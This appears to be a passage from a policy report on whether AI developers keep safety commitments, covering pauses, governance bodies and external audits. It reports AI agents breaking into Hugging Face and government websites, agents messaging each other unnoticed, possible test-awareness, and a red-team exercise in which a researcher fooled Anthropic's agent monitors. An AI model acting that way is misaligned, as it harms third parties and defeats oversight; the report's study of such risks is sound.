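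The measures did not last long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, while holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it rated Astra critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The company initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work and warned other customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

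How much of this had OpenAI promised? The answer differs by measure.

| Measure | What prompted it | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in | Not clearly |
| Pause of Astra work that lacked the new controls | A possible critical rating | Yes |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | A possible critical rating | In part; it required stronger safeguards |
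| Limited access to Astra's strongest hacking skills | The critical rating | In part; it required safeguards before release |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's own account supports this for Astra. But the first version of the framework, published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, allowed OpenAI to keep developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. In August 2026 OpenAI halted only part of its work on Astra. OpenAI alone also judged when the safeguards were sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for the previous model. Whether the remaining 8.5% is acceptable depends on the other layers of protection, which outsiders cannot easily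 assess.

Public evidence suggests that OpenAI kept the promise at least in part and accepted a real cost. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, although he was talking about significant slowdowns and OpenAI's lasted only weeks. The break-in also makes the case hard to interpret, because a company whose model has just attacked another business has strong reasons to improve its security, whatever its framework requires. In the earlier model's terms, the private benefit of compliance had risen along with the cost.

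OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its framework to cover training more fully. Constantin's report presents this as a rewrite of rules that no longer fit the company's systems. Adding requirements for training would strengthen the framework, but if the revision also loosened the critical level, it would repeat what Anthropic did in February.

### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

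Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI had already dissolved the team after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI never explained how to measure its pledge, so it could have supplied the computing evenly over the four years or left most of it until the fourth. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that the pledge has not come due. But it is more natural to call the pledge broken, because the company dissolved the team that was meant to receive the computing and sources describe a pattern of refusals. The evidence comes from former and current staff, because OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle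 the question.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge became a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total grew tenfold, the whole pledge would amount to only 2% of it. Cost relative to the company's size should therefore have predicted better compliance each year, which makes the failure to comply more informative.

OpenAI probably kept its 2026 monitoring despite the cost because it helped the company release a product. Without it, OpenAI could hardly have kept developing Astra under its own rules. Long-term alignment research competed with commercial models for the same chips and produced nothing OpenAI could sell that year. A grader who looks only at the percentage would rate the two promises alike, so it is better to also consider what the developer gets in return.

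### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic also slowed down in 2026. In mid-August, it saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training after incidents in tests. Teams that Anthropic had reassigned to security had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual work.

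On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced larger measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out a possible law for AI developers and describes Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following it voluntarily. The main measure was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in *pretraining* the next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The company wanted the time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it also began moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from model-building to safety and security.

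News reports differ on what else stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that this pause was to last until the company improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and that Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests. Neither report gives dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the pause may have ended by that date, begun after it or applied only to other models.

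Amodei presents the measures as voluntary, and the delay in pretraining does not appear to follow from any earlier promise. The halt to releases may have followed from one, because Anthropic had promised to maintain its protections against biological and chemical misuse, and releasing a model whose classifiers fell short of those protections would have broken that promise. But nothing in the reports links the halt to that promise, so a grader should leave both measures out of a count of kept commitments.

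The six-week training delay is still useful evidence of how large a setback Anthropic will accept. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are usually six to twelve months behind, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. These are upper limits, since Anthropic continued smaller experiments and expected to make up some of the lost time.

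A promise to delay for a fixed period also requires a developer to give up more progress as development speeds up, even if the wording stays the same. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace holds, a six-week delay in late 2026 would give up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay in late 2025.

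Anthropic's shares, listed eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. But Nolan notes that rumours of a major breakthrough in cryptography at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with safety. Still, it suggests that the announcement cost the company less than the phrase "very substantial" implies.

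Critics thought the measures were small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about a separate promise, under which Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. These objections concern whether the measures are strict enough, but the short period makes the promise more credible, because two weeks of restricted use costs Anthropic little. However, outsiders may be unable to see how the company uses an unreleased model.

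Amodei also said he would extend Anthropic's six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). As of December 2026 this promise is untested, and an outsider will struggle to show a breach because the condition is the company's own satisfaction.

Amodei argues that these choices fit a longer pattern in which Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he links to a list of examples he posted in October. Such a list can show that a company sometimes accepts a loss, but it is weaker evidence that the company will keep its next promise, because the company chose the examples and left out the occasions when it decided that a safeguard was too expensive. To forecast from the list, a grader would have to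 find out which choices an earlier promise required, estimate what each cost relative to revenue at the time, and add the comparable cases in which Anthropic decided the other way.

### Expensive and impossible safeguards

Developers often call a promise impossible to keep when they mean it is expensive. The difference matters because a developer with growing revenue can pay for an expensive safeguard but cannot immediately buy one that nobody knows how to build.

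A pause commitment complicates this, since it gives the developer a second way to comply. The developer can build the safeguard, at a cost of S, or hold the model back, at a cost of D. The cost of keeping the promise is the smaller of the two:

C = min(S, D).

If nobody can build the safeguard, S is effectively infinite and C equals D. The developer can still keep its promise, but doing so costs as much as the pause. Suppose a safeguard needs two years of research and holding the model back costs $417 million a month, as in the earlier example. The pause would cost $10 billion, a fifth of OpenAI's current yearly revenue, even if the company lost no customers to rivals, and it would surely lose many over two years.

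Anthropic's promise to protect its weights from state-backed attackers was in this position, because Karnofsky saw no way to keep it in time without a pause or something close to one. Anthropic's statement that the safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action" is therefore accurate about S but leaves out D. GovAI describes the problem as prohibitive cost, which is closer to the decision the company faced.

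If a developer promises to deliver a safeguard by a set date, with no option to pause, and the technology does not exist by then, the developer will break the promise however much it is willing to spend. Higher penalties will only encourage it to revise the promise sooner. A grader assessing such a promise should first check whether anyone has built the safeguard, and consider revenue only if someone has.

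Graders could have applied this reasoning to Anthropic well before 2026. RAND published its report on securing model weights in 2024, and it was clear then that a private company could not achieve the strongest level of security. The escape clause and revision provisions in Anthropic's policy were also public. A careful grader could have forecast that Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 promises and revise the later ones, but not when it would revise them.

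### How well cost has predicted conduct

The table sets the cases side by side. Only the first four involve an earlier promise.

| Promise or measure | Main cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | "Reasonable", by its own account | Kept, after it narrowed the security standard |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Possibly years of delay | Revised away in February 2026 |
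| OpenAI's safeguards for a critical model, 2026 | Weeks of delay and about 20% monitoring overhead | Kept at least in part |
| OpenAI's computing for alignment, 2023 | A fifth of its 2023 computing power, over four years | Broken, according to people familiar with the team |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining, 2026 | At least six weeks | No earlier promise required it |

Three of the four promises fit the indicator. The developers largely carried out the two whose costs were limited, and Anthropic withdrew the one whose cost had no upper limit. The exception is OpenAI's computing pledge, which OpenAI apparently did not keep even though its cost was fixed and shrinking relative to the company's size. Four cases from two companies are too few to measure how strong the relationship is.

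The two cases suggest that when a promise is expensive to keep, its form affects how it fails. Anthropic's pause commitment was part of a policy with an established procedure for revision, so the company could change the text before it had to act. OpenAI's computing pledge was a single announcement. Withdrawing it would have required another announcement and attracted criticism, whereas nobody outside the company could see how many chips the team received. For a developer that wanted to save computing power, it would have been easier to let the pledge lapse quietly.

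Developers seem able to accept short delays even when they are inconvenient. Both companies held back training for weeks in 2026, and Anthropic did so nine months after dropping its obligation to pause. A grader who concluded in February that Anthropic would never slow down by itself would have been wrong. But six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, and neither company has yet accepted a delay without a foreseeable end.

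Cost estimates deserve some suspicion, because a developer that abandons a promise has a reason to exaggerate what keeping it would have cost, and so does a developer that wants credit for a sacrifice. Anthropic has been in both positions within a year. Estimates made before the promise has to be kept are safer to use, even if rough, and they should rest on things the developer does not control, such as its release schedule, its rivals' progress and whether anyone has already built the safeguard.

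The most useful indicator is probably whether the cost of a commitment has a limit. If a developer promises to spend a stated sum or wait a stated number of days, a grader can divide the maximum cost by revenue. A promise to wait until a model is safe has no maximum cost, and a grader should expect the developer to revise it as the time to wait approaches, unless something other than cost prevents that.

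## Independence of governance

When keeping a promise could cost a developer an unlimited amount, its executives will probably want to revise it, so somebody else has to be able to refuse. That could be a director, a trustee or a safety committee. Most large companies call some of their directors independent, so the label tells a grader little. Four questions are more useful, and public documents usually answer at least part of each:

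- Can the person or body stop a release?
- Who appoints and removes them?
- Do they hold shares in the company or depend on its chief executive?
- What information do they receive?

A safety committee can stop a breach only if it learns of the breach in time, its members want to act, its formal powers cover the case, and its decision survives the reaction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the committee has a 50% chance of learning of a coming breach in time, and that when it does, the chances of meeting the other three conditions are 80%, 90% and 70%. It will then stop 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 25%, of breaches. Complete formal power would raise this only to 28%, while a 90% chance of learning of the breach would raise it to 45%. Developers publish much more about the powers of their safety bodies than about the information those bodies receive.

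A board's independence is different from the autonomy of the company's safety staff, who usually know more than the board but have less power. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Unlike the advisory group, the committee can overrule the chief executive, but only if it hears about the problem.

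### OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

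The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a set of conditions. The main ones appear in both the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
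- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings, and receives the information that its directors receive.

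These are strong formal powers, and OpenAI can't withdraw from the California memorandum without the attorney general's consent. The committee is also more independent than it was at first. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a committee of four directors, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had left the committee by September, when Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

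The arrangements for appointing people are weaker. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, notes that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supervising. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Nubank and BNY, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The California terms require most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

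The attorneys general had also required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who served only on its board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's requirement of two such directors, including the chair. California requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a new recruit would not count. That reading seems strained, so it is fairer to score the commitment as kept.

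As a member of OpenAI's board, Christiano is unlikely to approve every proposal. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He also thinks outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which are a better basis for judgment than his appointment.

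The OpenAI Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it had planned to spend in a year. Directors are supposed to ignore such losses under the rule that they consider only the mission, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

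The committee's access to information may be its biggest weakness. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, but that doesn't help if managers tell those directors nothing. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how information can fail to move up an organisation. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). There is no public record of whether the committee heard about any of these warnings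 before the attack. The committee is now overseeing OpenAI's investigation.

### Anthropic's Trust and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their successors and elect some of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, so a grader should check whether these terms still apply.

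The Trust has less direct control over releases than OpenAI's committee does. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Trust.

One important exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This is a real check on the reasoning behind most escape clauses. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so an executive may decide whether the trustees get a vote.

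| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, for any safety reason | Only where the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| Who appoints its members? | The Foundation's board, which largely overlaps with the company's | The existing trustees |
| Do members have a financial stake? | The published terms set no rule for the committee | No, under the 2023 design |
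| What does it see? | The chair sees what the company's directors see | Risk reports after executives approve them, and regular briefings |

The Trust gained some powers in April 2026. Version 3.0 had required Anthropic only to consult the board and the Trust when it chose outside reviewers for its risk reports. Version 3.2 lets the Trust request a review and gives it the power to approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's log of changes. It also makes the briefings a formal requirement. The power to approve reviewers is probably more important than it sounds, because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one.

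Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unproven ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

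This channel could give directors information that executives would rather withhold. Its main limitation for graders is that Anthropic investigates the reports itself and says only that it "may" tell the public about a serious breach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, so the useful comparison between companies is who reads the reports.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

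One or two founders control each of the other three developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk founded xAI and controls SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026. Directors who displease these founders could lose their seats.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, important decisions go to safety councils made up of Google's own people. Under Meta's, senior managers decide, and xAI's mostly identifies the decision-maker only as "we". None of the three gives an outside body the power to block a release. All three companies score well below OpenAI and Anthropic on the four questions, although their internal councils could have more influence than outsiders can see.

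### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board was, on paper, about as independent as a board can be. It answered to a nonprofit, no investor had a seat, and it could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. In terms of the four questions, the directors had the power to act but did not trust the information they were getting.

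Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days of his removal, and three of the four directors who had voted for it left the board.

The OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023 failed because other people could badly damage the company if the directors stood by it. If most of the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with few employees. Their brief public explanation probably weakened their position further, since it gave staff little reason to take their side.

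The directors did not accuse Altman of breaking a safety promise, so the episode did not test one. People still dispute whether the directors were right about the company. Piedmont Exedra reported that in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission, three witnesses, including one of these directors, suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling that mission.

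### Delays that safety bodies caused

OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified at the same trial that it had formally requested delays to models twice, and that at other times its requests for more information had held up a release. He said that nobody had resisted.

Kolter was describing his own committee, but he was under oath, and his testimony is the best evidence so far that an independent body can delay an AI model. There is no public record of which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what prompted them. Without those details, a grader can't tell whether the committee was enforcing a promise in OpenAI's framework or asking for something extra, or whether executives would have waited anyway.

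The delays probably survived because postponing a model for a few days or weeks does not endanger anyone's job or shares, whereas dismissing the chief executive did. The committee may still be unable to impose an expensive delay. Fortune (2026) called the two-week training pause in August 2026 the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, so the delays Kolter described in May evidently affected only releases.

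Safety staff can also delay a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The report does not mention the board's committee.

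The researchers were lucky in their timing. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without permission, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Their success is weak evidence of what would happen if he disagreed with them.

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an earlier internal body, had less success. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had offered in India before the board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model was very dangerous, but wanted the company to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were low. An internal safety body can't do much about a business partner that already has the model.

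Anthropic's log of changes up to May 2026 records no case of the board or the Trust delaying or blocking a release. The company delayed its work later that year but presented those delays as its own decisions.

### Who approved Anthropic's revision

Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pause commitment is a better test than any of these delays, because it involved a specific promise and a body that was supposed to protect the company's mission. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Earlier versions had much the same rule. The trustees could therefore advise on the change but not veto it, although they could influence the outcome through the directors they had elected.

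Anthropic's log records what changed but not how the directors voted, what the trustees advised or whether anyone objected. The Trust gained its new powers over outside review two months later, and the log includes no reason for this. The trustees may have asked for something in return, or Anthropic may simply have been filling in details.

The directors and trustees may well have agreed with the change. The argument that a lone pause would leave the least careful developers in charge appeals to people who care about safety as well as to shareholders. A director with no shares and a duty to the public could accept it in good faith, as GovAI's two analysts largely did. Independence can stop executives from abandoning a promise for selfish reasons, but it does not protect a promise that the decision-makers have come to think is a mistake.

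### How much weight to give independence

Independence should still help in principle, because it changes whose losses the decision-maker counts, even if the law and the chance of getting caught stay the same. Suppose delaying a model would cost a developer $400 million and spare the public an expected $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear only $100 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. An executive who considers only the company would release the model, since the delay would cost $400 million to avoid a $100 million loss, but a director who counts everyone's losses would delay it to prevent the full $1 billion of harm.

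The record so far gives only weak support for the idea that independent governance helps a developer keep its safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most independent governing bodies, yet by Zhu's count they weakened, removed or moved a much larger share of their commitments than Meta, which Zuckerberg controls. This shows that independent bodies have not kept the texts of safety frameworks intact. It doesn't show that they are harmful, because OpenAI and Anthropic had also made more demanding commitments, and both slowed their own work in 2026.

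A grader should give more credit for a power that somebody has used than for an unused one. The next most useful evidence is a right to information that bypasses the chief executive, such as a reporting channel to a director. Formal control over appointments deserves less weight, at least while employees, investors and computing suppliers can threaten to leave.

### Departures of safety staff

Outsiders sometimes treat the resignation of safety researchers as an early warning that a developer is about to break its promises. The reasoning is sound, because staff learn about broken promises first and often have few other ways to protest. The best example is OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research. Jan Leike was especially critical of the company when he resigned in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and reports followed later that month that his team had not received the promised computing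 power.

Other departures are harder to interpret. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave that July, after a series of other exits. Not For Private Gain notes that the head of safety systems, apparently the same person, announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. Despite the timing, nothing public connects his departure to the attack. People also move between companies for ordinary reasons. Several former OpenAI employees have joined Anthropic, and OpenAI hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026.

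A public protest doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is about to break its commitments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he saw as irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Within three months, Anthropic had announced a six-week delay in training its next model. Coxon may have been right about the industry, but a grader who took his resignation as a sign that Anthropic was about to become less careful would have been surprised by the delay.

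Ordinary turnover creates most of the noise in safety staff departures as an indicator. If a developer has five senior safety staff and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Larger companies also have more departures and get more press attention.

When a senior safety employee leaves, their stated reasons are more useful for forecasting than the departure itself. Suppose such a departure comes before 40% of kept promises and 60% of those not kept. The likelihood ratio, which compares how often a sign appears in the two groups, is 40/60, or 0.67, so a forecast that starts at a 50% chance of the promise being kept falls only to 40%. Now suppose the person publicly describes a specific failure, such as a team not getting the computing power it was promised, and that this happens before 4% of kept promises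 and 20% of the others. The ratio is 0.2, and the forecast falls from 50% to 17%. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but a grader can at least record whether a departing employee named a particular commitment, and ignore unexplained departures.

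## External verification

Departing staff can expose a broken commitment only if they know about it and decide to speak. An outside reviewer with access to a developer's records can look for breaches routinely, which should raise the chance of detecting one. However, "external review" can refer to several activities, most of which don't involve checking whether the developer kept its commitments.

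### Four kinds of external review

| Kind of review | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | How capable or dangerous is the model? | METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Review of a risk report | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
| Compliance audit | Did the developer do what its framework requires? | Anthropic's promised annual review of its procedures |
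| Reading of public documents | Do the developer's publications reveal a breach? | AI Lab Watch's discovery that xAI had exceeded its limit on dishonesty |

METR does more than one kind of external verification. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of companies' risk assessments.

Only a compliance audit directly checks whether a developer is keeping its commitments. A model test can show that a commitment has been triggered, but not what the developer did next. A reviewer of a risk report judges the developer's reasoning, which can be sound even if the developer skipped a step it had promised. Watchdogs can catch a breach only if the developer has published enough to reveal it.

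In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect these reviews to increase developers' adherence to their frameworks, partly because employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. Their evidence for this comes from other industries. Some of the fourteen authors work for organisations that might carry out the reviews, such as METR.

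### How a compliance audit works

An auditor first turns the framework into a list of checkable obligations. The table lists five such obligations from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

| Obligation | Evidence an auditor could request |
|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Publication dates |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Distribution list and access records |
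| Update the board every quarter on reports of non-compliance | Board papers |
| Brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust "regularly" | Dates and contents of the briefings |
| Keep to the safeguards described in the last risk report, or report any changes | Software settings, logs and records of changes |

An outsider can check only the publication dates. Anthropic's first two risk reports came out about six months apart, in February and August 2026. Checking the other obligations requires internal records and a definition of "regularly". The auditor should settle that definition before seeing the evidence, because otherwise almost any number of briefings will pass. The auditor shouldn't simply accept the interpretation of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

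The auditor then requests evidence. Homewood and colleagues describe four types, ranging from organisation charts and public policies to internal reports, staff interviews and direct inspection of technical systems. Organisation charts and policies show only what a company intends to do. To find out what it does, the auditor has to examine individual cases, and should be the one to choose them. If a safeguard is missing in 5% of cases, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one such case. A sample of 60 raises this to 95%.

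Interviews can reveal undocumented problems. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about breaches they have not reported to senior management, although Homewood and colleagues warn that others may censor themselves. An auditor can reduce this self-censorship by choosing whom to interview and keeping managers out of the room.

The auditor then records a finding for each obligation and lets the company correct factual errors. The company can publish anything from a detailed report to a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, or it can publish nothing. It must also decide whether to delay any work until it has fixed the failures. Homewood and colleagues' "minimalist" option involves a public acknowledgement and no delays. A developer that chose this option could truthfully say it had commissioned a review, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether it had met its obligations.

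### Anthropic's review terms

One of Anthropic's two promises about external review is to commission a third party to check, about once a year, whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that executives approved a risk assessment without considering whether the assessment was any good.

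Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025 Anthropic had committed to compliance reviews, so at least one should have come due by the middle of 2026. No findings appear to be public. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing them, so the right score is "undisclosed", since Anthropic may have commissioned the review and kept the results private.

The other promise is to get an outside review of a risk report, but it binds Anthropic only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI calls "a very high bar". The public version must also omit so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but it did not do so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz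 would have asked for one next time "at minimum".

When a review is compulsory, the terms are fairly strong. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue and reputation should not "depend entirely" on it and similar companies, though a reviewer that got 90% of its income from AI companies might still qualify. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

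The review also comes late. The board and Trust see the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days and says it will try to move the review earlier. Under the current timetable, reviewers are more likely to correct the public record than to prevent a bad decision.

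### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, including some that Anthropic did not have to submit. The first was a pilot on *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, and Anthropic (2025) edited its report in response to this review and an internal one.

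METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. For the review, Anthropic shared the five passages it had removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought some supporting arguments were weak, partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections.

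METR next examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In one question, it asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could still have been considerable.

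Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered the miscount a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and the model's months in public use.

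The terms of this review affect how much weight a grader gives it. Anthropic supplied the evidence and could veto publication, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way. METR wants to replace the veto with a right to redact sensitive information. In its account of the process, METR does not say whether Anthropic paid for the work.

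These reviews changed what Anthropic wrote, but there is no public sign that they changed a release. They could hardly have stopped the release of Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. METR's confidence depended partly on the absence of major incidents since the release, evidence that a reviewer working before release would not have had.

METR has had deeper access at least once. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This exercise tested whether the safeguard worked, which a procedural audit would not necessarily do.

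### Other developers and reviewers

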